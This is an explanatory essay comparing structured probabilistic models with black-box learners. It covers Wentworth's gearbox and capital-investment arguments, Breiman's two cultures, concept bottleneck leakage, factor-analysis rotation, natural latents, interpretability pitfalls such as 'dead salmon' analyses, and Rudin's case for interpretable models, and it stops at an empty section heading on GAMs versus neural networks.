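# Structured Probabilistic Models and Black-Box Learners: Interpretability, Generalisation and Robustness to Optimisation

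## What separates a structured model from a black-box learner?

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how data might arise. People build one to predict unseen data or to learn about the system that produced the data, and often to do both. The builder of a structured model intends its parts and adjustable numbers to correspond to things in the world, such as an infection rate or the slope of a demand curve. A black-box learner is a general-purpose method, such as a random forest or a neural network, that finds a function from inputs to outputs without any claim about the process connecting them. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have argued for decades over which works better, and they have not always defined the distinction in the same way.

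### Probability models in brief

A probability model, written p(data | parameters), is a rule with adjustable numbers called parameters. Once these are set, the rule gives a probability to every possible data set. For example, if a drawing pin lands point up with probability θ on each toss, the probability of a particular sequence of ten tosses with seven point up is p(data | θ) = θ⁷(1 − θ)³. When the data are fixed and θ varies, the same expression is called the likelihood. It is about 0.0022 at θ = 0.7 and 0.00098 at θ = 0.5. Fitting a model means using data to set its parameters, and the simplest way is to choose the value with the highest likelihood, which here is 0.7.

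A Bayesian analyst assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. Suppose θ can only be 0.5 or 0.7, and the analyst's prior, set before seeing any tosses, gives each a probability of one half. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, puts about 69% on 0.7.

Suppose the pins come from a box containing two makes, and nobody records which make is tossed each time. The make is a latent variable, an unobserved variable that affects the data and that the analyst has to infer. If someone later tosses the pins onto carpet instead of a table, the old θ may be wrong. This is a simple example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is fitted and those in which it is used.

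A probability model can also generate artificial data when run forwards. OpenSourceEcon's *Introduction to Structural Estimation* requires this of a "data generating process", its term for a simplified account of what caused the observations.

Black-box learning usually starts from prediction error. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the common approach, which is to choose a set of candidate functions from inputs to outputs and then search it for the one with the smallest average error on the data. Economists choose a small set of readable functions, while machine-learning researchers choose a huge set that can approximate almost anything and that a computer can search efficiently.

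Her running example is the certain sum a person would accept in place of a lottery ticket. A power-utility model computes that sum as (Σ pᵢzᵢ^α)^(1/α), where the zᵢ are the prizes, the pᵢ are their probabilities and α is the only parameter. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, α = 1 gives $50 and α = 0.5 gives $25, so a lower α describes a more cautious person. A random forest fits many decision trees to the same lotteries. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes–no questions and predicts one sum per group, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. A neural network passes the prizes and probabilities through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Neither uses a theory of risk. Functions this flexible can memorise their data, so researchers judge them on a test set that was not used for fitting.

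### The gearbox

*Gears vs Behavior* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates what a black-box learner leaves out. It imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a contest to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. The organisers collect hundreds of thousands of readings, release 70% for training and keep the other 30% hidden as a test set. Hundreds of teams enter, and the best teams merge their entries into one very large model that predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately.

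One such box might have three gears in a row and another five. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so with any odd number of them the wheel turns the same way as the crank. If the end gears match, the gears in the middle don't affect the wheel's speed. The two boxes therefore behave identically from outside, and p(readings | three gears) equals p(readings | five gears) for every possible set of readings. By Bayes' rule, the odds between three and five gears then stay at their prior value, however many readings are taken. In statistical terms, the number of gears is not identifiable from data of this kind.

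Wentworth calls a model gears-level if it makes falsifiable predictions about a system's internals, separate from its visible behaviour. Such a model could predict every reading correctly and still turn out to be false when someone opens the box. For example, the claim "There are three gears in here" could be disproved this way, whereas the contest-winning model could not, because it makes no predictions about what is inside. So on Wentworth's account, a model that someone could learn completely from behaviour, without side information such as a look inside, is not a full gears-level model.

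Knowing how the gears inside the box work is useful even to someone who only wants to predict the wheel. A person who can see the gears can predict the wheel at once, with hardly any readings. They can also predict it when a motor turns the crank faster than any hand ever did, because the gears are the same, even though the contest data contain nothing at those speeds. Now suppose the box has a switch that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever thrown it. When someone does, the contest winner will fail completely, while a person who knows the gears can see what the switch does.

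These examples assume that the model has the right gears. A three-gear model with no switch will mispredict the wheel just as badly once someone throws the switch, and the number of gears alone is not enough to predict the speed at which their teeth will shear. A structured model has the advantage only if its account of the mechanism is correct and fairly complete.

An analyst can learn something about a box's internals from its behaviour. If the box held a flywheel, the wheel's rotation would depend on the crank's past motion as well as its current motion, so an analyst who finds no such dependence can rule out a flywheel of any size. Strong prior knowledge can let an analyst infer more, as when the physicist E. T. Jaynes inferred the shape of some nineteenth-century dice from a record of their rolls. Wentworth also grants that models without gears can predict very well when data is abundant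 and conditions are stable. The Alignment Forum's entry *gears level* traces the metaphor to an earlier post by Valentine, who warned that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness".

### Two cultures, and the economists' version

Statisticians had much of this argument eighteen years earlier. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman drew nature as a box that takes in input variables x and produces responses y. Members of the "data modeling culture" fill the box with an assumed random process, estimate its parameters, and check it with goodness-of-fit tests and residuals, the gaps between fitted and actual values. Members of the "algorithmic modeling culture" treat the inside as unknown, look for any function that predicts y from x, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture, and he thought this harmed the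 field. He argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model is a poor copy of nature's.

Many of the models Breiman attacked had no gears in Wentworth's sense. One was a regression of professors' salaries on gender and academic measures, which doesn't describe how a university sets pay. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, argue that his division left out mechanistic models. These come from scientific theory, like the equations epidemiologists use to describe how a population moves from susceptible to exposed to infectious to removed, and they are much closer to having visible gears. Eloyan (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, instead divides the algorithmic side into interpretable and complex algorithms.

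The statistician David Cox, in a comment printed with Breiman's paper, raised the point that Wentworth later made with the motor. Cox wrote that much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, and that such predictions are less reliable without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, but disagreed about how often statisticians face such problems with enough knowledge to write down a good model.

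Economists distinguish structural from reduced-form models. Ransom, in *Introduction to Structural Models*, a set of lecture notes, traces the word "structure" to papers of 1950, where it meant a data generating process: a set of relations among observed and latent variables that implies a distribution for the observations. The reduced form was what an economist got by solving those relations for the outcomes. Say that demand is Q = a − bP and supply is Q = c + dP, with P the price and Q the quantity. Solving the pair gives

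P = (a − c)/(b + d) and Q = (ad + bc)/(b + d).

Endlessly many combinations of a, b, c and d produce the same usual price and quantity in a market. An economist can forecast next month's price in an unchanged market without knowing which combination is correct. But a new sales tax of t per unit will raise the price that buyers pay by td/(b + d), which depends on the slopes b and d, so the usual price and quantity aren't enough to predict the increase. Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic policy models concerns a similar gap between forecasting under unchanged conditions and predicting the effects of a new policy.

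Usage has since changed, and Ransom calls both modern senses misnomers. "Reduced form" now tends to mean a simple estimate that relies on randomised or nearly random variation, while "structural" tends to mean a harder, usually nonlinear model with many explicit assumptions. To find out whether reading to children helps them, a reduced-form researcher would assign some families to read and others not to, then compare test scores. A structural researcher would fit a model of how children acquire skills and use it to simulate a world without reading. The trial is not a black-box learner, because it is designed to isolate a cause, but its results are similarly hard to extend to new settings. Ransom uses gravity as an analogy. Dropping objects on Earth measures Earth's gravity, but working out the figure for Mars requires a model of what determines gravity.

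### Four properties that people run together

Each of these divisions bundles several properties, and they come apart quite easily.

A black-box learner can be closely tailored to its subject. In the 1970s Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its molecular fragments. The decision tree was built from 1,500 yes–no questions based on the known signs of chlorine. It was 95% accurate on compounds with and without chlorine, although it contained no description of how a molecule breaks up.

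The number of parameters does not settle the matter either. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) objects that Breiman kept confusing data models with parametric ones, meaning models with a fixed and usually short list of parameters. The equation Y = f(X) + ε, where f can be any function and ε is random noise, is already a data model. It covers a neural network as well as a straight line. As for names, Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts the generalised additive model, a regression that sums one curve per input, among models small enough to fit on an index card. Its user can point to the curve for age without supposing that nature adds up curves. (Whether such labels help anyone understand a model is a further dispute.)

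A model can be probabilistic and still be a black box. Breiman said his division came down to one question, "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?", and he put Bayesians among those who do. A Bayesian neural network does not fit this division well, because it has a prior and a posterior over every weight, but no weight represents anything in particular.

| Model | Tailored or general-purpose | Parameters | Named parts | Probabilistic |
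|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | General-purpose | Few, usually one per input | Yes, one coefficient per input | Yes, once the analyst states a noise distribution |
| Bayesian network (one probability factor per variable, given its parents in a graph) | Usually tailored | A handful to thousands | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanistic simulator | Tailored | Usually few | Yes | Only if the builder adds randomness |
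| Random forest | General-purpose | Very many split points | Inputs only | Not in its usual form |
| Bayesian neural network | General-purpose | Thousands or more | Inputs and outputs only | Yes |
| Large language model | General-purpose | Typically billions | Inputs and outputs only | Yes, it gives a probability to each next fragment of text |

A model is structured if its builder claims that its parts match parts of the system. No column in the table identifies these models, and for two of the rows, regression and Bayesian networks, the answer depends on how the model is used. A regression of a spring's stretch on the weight hung from it estimates a physical property of the spring, but the same arithmetic applied to salaries may estimate nothing outside the data. The arrows in a Bayesian network can stand for causes, or they can be a convenient way to factor a probability distribution.

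A single model can also combine structured and black-box parts. Miller and colleagues wanted to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. Standard time-series models and neural networks often predicted a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin, even though insulin lowers glucose. A simulator of insulin and glucose got the direction right but was too rigid for data from real patients, who misreport meals and move about. Their hybrid kept the simulator but let its parameters change over time. A simple linear process drives the changes, and a neural network converts that process into physiological quantities.

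### Gears as a capital investment

In a companion essay, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), Wentworth argued that structure is worth the effort of finding it. Most people can get through a maze once by trial and error. Someone who has to solve the same maze repeatedly, with different starting points and exits, may do better to look first for a long chain of walls with a single gap. Finding the gap may take as long as solving the maze, but it saves effort on every later trip because any shortest path from one side to the other must go through it.

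Wentworth's commercial example is a company that refinances car loans. It can test hundreds of advertisements and keep the ones that work, or it can obtain credit data and learn what kind of people its customers are. Testing is cheaper and pays off immediately. But when the company moves to a new advertising channel, different people see the advertisements and it has to start testing again, whereas what it learned about borrowers with poor credit probably still holds. In data analysis, Wentworth contrasts training a neural network or random forest with building a probabilistic graphical model, such as a Bayesian network. The builder proposes a structure based on knowledge of the subject, compares it statistically with rival structures, and looks for side information to confirm it.

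The essay makes testable claims. It says that black-box methods are usually much cheaper and faster, but that the models they produce rarely generalise. It also says that these models are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises the proxy. For example, an advertisement chosen for its clicks may attract people who click but never refinance. Finally, it says that owners have to rebuild black-box models when conditions change, while gears-level knowledge remains useful.

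Wentworth's essay supports these claims with illustrations and very little measurement. Its closest thing to a test is an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. The groups often found the best settings but hardly improved at predicting how untried settings would perform. This is decent evidence that people can optimise something without understanding it, but it does not show that people who understood the wheel would have saved enough effort on the next one to make up for the effort of understanding the first.

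Readers of the essay objected that black-box techniques are more general than structured models. A neural network may teach a doctor less about medicine than a graphical model would, but the same technique also recognises images and transcribes speech, which the graphical model does not do. Wentworth agreed that the methods are general but not that the models they produce are. He argued that learning how to run advertising tests is an investment, whereas the result of any one test goes out of date. Breiman had given a critic much the same answer in 2001, that a changed context calls for new data and a refitted model but not necessarily a new way of building one. The writer mr-hire, in a talk that discussed the essay, mostly agreed with Wentworth but thought his readers too quick to assume that gears-level models are worth building.

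Large language models have since made it harder to distinguish a method from a model. People use one fitted network, without refitting it, to translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and the cost of training it also looks a lot like a capital investment.

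## Do named parts make a model interpretable?

People mean several things by understanding a model, and naming its parts helps with only some of them. The power-utility model seems easier to understand than a large language model because it has one parameter, α, which stands for a person's attitude to risk, while the language model has billions of unnamed parameters.

### Three senses of transparency

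Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that many authors call their models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguished three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure and means being able to prove how it behaves, for example that it will settle on a single solution even for new data.

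The power-utility model does well on all three. Anyone with a calculator can work out its prediction for a lottery, α has a plain meaning, and an analyst can plot the average error for every value of α and look for the lowest point. Small structured models don't always do well on the third. If someone tosses each pin in the box of two makes of drawing pin ten times, the model needs a landing rate for each make and the share of pins that belong to the first make. Swapping the two makes throughout leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a fitting program that starts from different points can give opposite answers about which make is which.

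Lipton doubted the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A regression with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a small neural network. Decomposing a model into named coefficients can also mislead. In a regression of flu risk on vaccination and other inputs, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

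The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) replied in *ML interpretability* that the flu example concerns understanding *with* a model, meaning what someone can learn about the world from it. Understanding *of* a model means knowing what function it computes. Linear models do very well by this second standard because each input has its own weight, the effects add up, and a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. Räz set aside whether the function matches the world. But the builder of a structured model claims such a match, so simulatability and decomposability can't establish that the model's parts correspond to the things they are named after.

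### The label argument

In 2019 Wentworth had held up probabilistic graphical models as an example of gears and neural networks as an example of their absence. Three years later, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he argued that graphical models are no easier to interpret. His example is a small Bayesian network of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. The season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The network computes the probability of any combination as

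p(season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(rain | season) · p(wet | sprinkler, rain) · p(slippery | wet).

A computer doesn't use the words when it evaluates this product. Wentworth points out that the same formula could describe his sleep, where the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings doesn't change the predictions, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about.

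Wentworth takes interpreting a system to mean connecting its internal quantities to things outside it. Researchers who find a neuron that responds reliably to trees have done this for one part of a neural network. To do it for a graphical model, they would have to ignore the word "tree" on a node and find out what the node actually corresponds to, and he thinks they are no better at this than at reading neurons. He suggested that people are lucky that deep learning is winning, because its neurons have no labels to make people think they understand them.

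The argument is strongest for latent variables. If the rain node's values come from a rain gauge, people can check the gauge. A neural network's inputs can be checked in the same way, so this gives the graphical model no advantage. But if nobody measures rain, the node's values are fitted only to make the observed variables likely, and a drain that overflows in spring might explain those variables as well as rain does.

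### How far the replies go

In the comments on the essay, one reader called the title too strong, arguing that a probabilistic program that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000. The sprinkler network supports this, since its arrows rule out all but two of the 120 ways to match five names to five nodes, and those two differ only in swapping rain and sprinkler. But the arrows don't determine the list of names, because the sleep story fits them equally well.

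The same reader added that if the two models have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither is interpretable. Another reader doubted that the gap is usually large, arguing that a flexible probabilistic program will generally need about as many parameters as a neural network. This reader allowed for two exceptions: the modeller may understand the process well enough to constrain the program, as in some physics experiments, or the data may be so noisy that a simple model extracts all the information in them. So the reply works for the small models that scientists write by hand, but is much weaker for large learned ones.

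A second group of replies concerned structure. One commenter, who works on probabilistic programming, argued that learned programs tend to stay readable because the computer assembles them from building blocks that people design. The commenter also cited the Unity game engine and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as examples of large models that people can use and extend although no individual understands all of them. These are good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. But people wrote those systems piece by piece, and the commenter admitted that methods for making a computer do the same are at an early stage.

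Another reader asked what would happen if researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on some big Bayesian network. The researchers would consider this huge progress, even if they couldn't interpret the nodes. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly has this knowledge from the start. Even without labels, they know how the parts combine, though not what the parts refer to.

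The reply that comes closest to Wentworth's central claim is that engineers can train each piece of a system to do a job people have defined, such as finding the lane boundaries on a road, instead of optimising the whole system for its final output. They can then test the piece's label by comparing its output with real lane markings, a test the label would otherwise lack.

### Units that carry more than their names

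*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes image models with named parts. One network scores several concepts in an X-ray, such as the presence of bone spurs, and a second predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. Experts label the concepts in the training images, and training pushes each score towards its label. Overall, these models made about as few errors as ordinary networks, and a doctor who spots a wrong score can correct it and get a new prediction.

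*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input images. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues traced such problems to the graded scores, which can carry extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes their test, in which a model must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even but has concept units for only two digits.

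If one of the two digits is odd, the other is even, and all ten digits are equally common, correct yes–no answers from both units show whether the digit is odd or even only when it is one of those two. The other eight are half odd and half even, so the best possible accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. But scores of 0.02 and 0.10 both mean "probably not a four", and the difference between them may depend on which other digit is in the picture. A second network that learns to use this difference can do better than 60%. Researchers call this leakage, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible from the true concepts.

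*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training a unit to predict a concept pushes it towards sufficiency but does nothing to make it minimal.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. None of the concepts covers this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the information about spread too. The researchers also ran a synthetic test where the right answer was "concept 1 or concept 2". When they put very little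 weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for concept 1 came to look more like the final answer than like concept 1.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit called "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team. A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts from the image and bypasses its concepts.

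*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and was almost as good at recognising the concepts. The larger model's training included a penalty for getting the species wrong after the true concepts were filled in. On average, 4.3 of its five most important units for a species were also in the leak-free model's top five, about the same overlap as between two leak-free models trained from different random starts.

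These results show that a leaky model can use its named units in the ordinary way. The model still isn't fully interpretable, because the extra 26 points of accuracy depend on information that the 22 names don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a leak-free model with the same 22 names explains no more and predicts much worse.

### When the data can't choose between the parts

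Concept labels at least tell the training procedure what each unit is for. Often nobody has such labels, and the modeller hopes that fitting will recover the latent variables. In factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities, it can't do so without further assumptions. The model is

x = Wz + noise,

where x holds a pupil's scores, measured from the average, and z holds the unobserved abilities, or factors, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The entries of W, called loadings, state how strongly each score depends on each factor. The covariance of the scores is WWᵀ plus the covariance of the noise. If R is any rotation, then RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, and the covariance stays the same.

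Suppose there are two tests, mathematics and reading, each with a noise variance of 1. Writing each matrix row by row, with mathematics first, let

W = [3, 1; 1, 3].

The first factor mainly raises the mathematics score and the second mainly raises the reading score, so an analyst would probably call them mathematical and verbal ability. Now rotate by 45 degrees, using R = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71]. This gives

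WR = [2.83, −1.41; 2.83, 1.41].

Here the first factor raises both scores equally, while the second raises reading and lowers mathematics. The analyst would probably call them general ability and a leaning towards words. Yet both matrices give each test a variance of 11 and the pair a covariance of 6. Normally distributed scores with a mean of zero are fully described by their variances and covariance, so any data set has the same likelihood under both models, however many pupils sit the tests. Rotating the factors by other angles gives infinitely many more models with that same likelihood.

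This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict scores, as *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) notes, but it matters to anyone who interprets the factors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that fixing the loadings in any factor model requires an assumption that a rotation would break. According to *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025), unrestricted loadings are never identifiable, but declaring some of them to be zero can fix the rest up to their signs. In the example, an analyst who declares that mathematics does not depend on the second factor gets [3.16, 0; 1.90, 2.53], a third set of loadings that fits the scores exactly as well as the other two.

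*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 complaint by the statistician Brian Everitt that investigators name their factors and then imply that these "have a reality of their own". He thought latent variables could still be very helpful to a scientist who already has a theory that the factors are meant to represent.

### Natural latents

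Wentworth and David Lorell have looked for cases in which people who make the same predictions must also share a concept. *Natural Latents* (2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, a condition called mediation. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that its value can be worked out from either observation alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

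If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, it is information they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ provides no further information about X₁. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too.

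The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. A fairly small portion of the gas is enough to estimate it very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of two distant portions are roughly independent. An exact natural latent requires X₁ and X₂ to obey an exact constraint, so most interesting cases are approximate. The theorems still hold with small errors.

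The theorem implies that some human concepts must be present in a neural network. If a concept is natural over two parts of the world, and the network has internal variables that predict both parts correctly and account for the whole connection between them, then some function of those variables gives the concept. The theorem does not provide the function or limit its complexity, and people still have to work out which words go with which variables. It also gives no guarantee for concepts that fail its conditions, such as the number of gears in Wentworth's gearbox, which fails redundancy because no set of crank and wheel readings reveals it.

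Natural latents also don't settle the choice between rotated factors. If pupils sit hundreds of tests, each half of the results is enough to estimate mathematical and verbal ability closely, so the pair is approximately natural. But any rotation of the pair is equally natural, because each version determines the other. Alice may use these two factors while Bob uses general ability and a leaning towards words, and the theorem gives no grounds for calling either choice wrong.

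### Reading a network's internals

Researchers can measure and change every internal quantity in a neural network, which they can't do with a pupil or a sealed gearbox, but they can still find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions because it involved a great many statistical tests with no correction for their number.

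The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after randomising its weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found internal directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, also predicted the sentiment with some success, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, for which the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

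The paper describes non-identifiability as the more serious problem. Sometimes many explanations fit the same observations, and researchers can narrow them down by allowing only simpler ones. At other times a network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers need more varied interventions to tell them apart. Exhaustive studies of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

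Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate one such intervention, activation patching, on a network that classifies sounds. They saved one module's output while the network processed a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then substituted it for that module's output while the network processed a recording of rain. When they did this with the first module, the network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner.

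Unlike a correlation, this is direct evidence that the module affects the answer. But swapping in the output of the second or third module also changed the answer, and these swaps alone don't show whether the three modules form a single chain or act through separate routes. For a small Bayesian network, the formula gives the effect of each node on the others. Patching recovers a little of that information for a neural network, but it doesn't show what the module's output represents.

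Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to tell what a model's internal activity stands for. A common tool for this problem is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Cirillo and colleagues report that researchers have used such features to remove unwanted concepts from image generators, but warn that the list may not contain the concept someone is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that these autoencoders also find apparently meaningful features in random networks.

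Another approach is to give neurons a meaning during training. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary bird classifier, overwrote them during training with the true values of 22 concepts, and penalised the network when it then got the species wrong. The neurons came to track the concepts even though nothing in the training rewarded them for predicting the concepts. They averaged 81% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and units trained directly on the concept labels reached 94%. When he filled in the correct values on test images, the network also became better at naming the species.

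## Does choosing an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Many people who build predictive models believe they must choose between a model they can read and one that predicts well. Breiman held this view in 2001, when he gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The dispute since then has mostly concerned accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data, rather than accuracy when conditions change.

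### The case against a trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly covers tables whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as a person's age or number of past convictions. She argues that when such data is well prepared, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

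One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 items of information about each person. A program called CORELS produced a three-rule alternative. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

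CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if published. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that a short rule list can match a long questionnaire, but not that it can match a powerful learning algorithm. However, Rudin adds that standard and interpretable machine-learning tools are about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks get 1% of entries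 wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that comparing algorithms on a fixed data set can't measure.

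Some people try to avoid the choice by keeping the black box and fitting a second, readable model to its outputs to explain them. Rudin objects that if the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it wrongly explains the other 10%.

### Rashomon sets

Her 2025 essay on Breiman gives a more general reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. It starts from the Rashomon effect, his name for the fact that many quite different models often predict the same data about equally well. His example was a regression that uses five of 30 available inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many may fit almost as well as the best.

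In a large class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance, such as one percentage point, of the lowest error in the class. If this set is large and varied, it is likely to include a model simple enough to read, and that model's error is at most one percentage point above the lowest.

Noisy outcomes enlarge the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose the best possible model predicts "yes" for people whose chance of an event is 55% and "no" for people whose chance is 45%. A simpler rule gives the opposite answer for a tenth of these people. Its accuracy is ten points lower for that tenth but only one point lower overall, so it is still in the set. If the chances were 95% and 5%, the same disagreement would lower overall accuracy by nine points.

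For a large Rashomon set to contain a simple model, the simple models must also resemble the accurate ones. For example, a light might come on whenever an odd number of ten switches are up, with all 1,024 settings equally common. More than 10²³ functions disagree with the correct rule on ten settings or fewer, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the Rashomon set is enormous. But it contains no short decision tree. Although the rule is easy to state in English, a tree that checks nine switches or fewer does no better than guessing, because the unchecked switches can always reverse the answer.

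The argument also has less force when a small loss of accuracy matters, or when the inputs nearly determine the outcome. For example, a clear photograph is usually enough to identify what it shows. Someone also has to find the simple model, which Rudin accepts is often a hard computational problem and takes knowledge of the subject.

The Rashomon effect both helps and hurts the case for structured models. Breiman used it to criticise statisticians who drew conclusions about nature from a well-fitting model, since many other models would have fitted as well and led to different conclusions. The accuracy of the CORELS list shows that some simple predictor exists, but the list doesn't describe why anyone commits a crime or why the police make an arrest. A structured model's form also has to match the process that generates the data, and the Rashomon set may not contain a model of that form.

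### Generalised additive models

Much of the evidence on tables concerns generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM predicts the average outcome from k inputs as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k),

where each g is a smooth curve. Fitting software builds each curve as a weighted sum of standard curves and penalises roughness, so that the result doesn't follow every accident of the data. For yes–no outcomes, the sum usually gives the log-odds of a yes. An analyst can plot each input's curve on its own.

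In return, the analyst gives up interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose two drugs are each harmless alone but together carry a 20% risk of a bad reaction. A study has equal numbers of patients on neither drug, on each drug alone and on both. For these four groups, the sum of two separate effects that minimises squared error predicts risks of −5%, 5%, 5% and 15%. A neural network can represent the interaction because it passes both inputs through the same function. An analyst who suspects the interaction can add a term g₁₂(x₁, x₂) to the GAM and plot it as a surface, but 20 inputs have 190 possible pairs.

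Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are GAMs that build their curves from many small decision trees. The software can also search for a limited number of feature pairs worth adding.

### GAMs against neural networks

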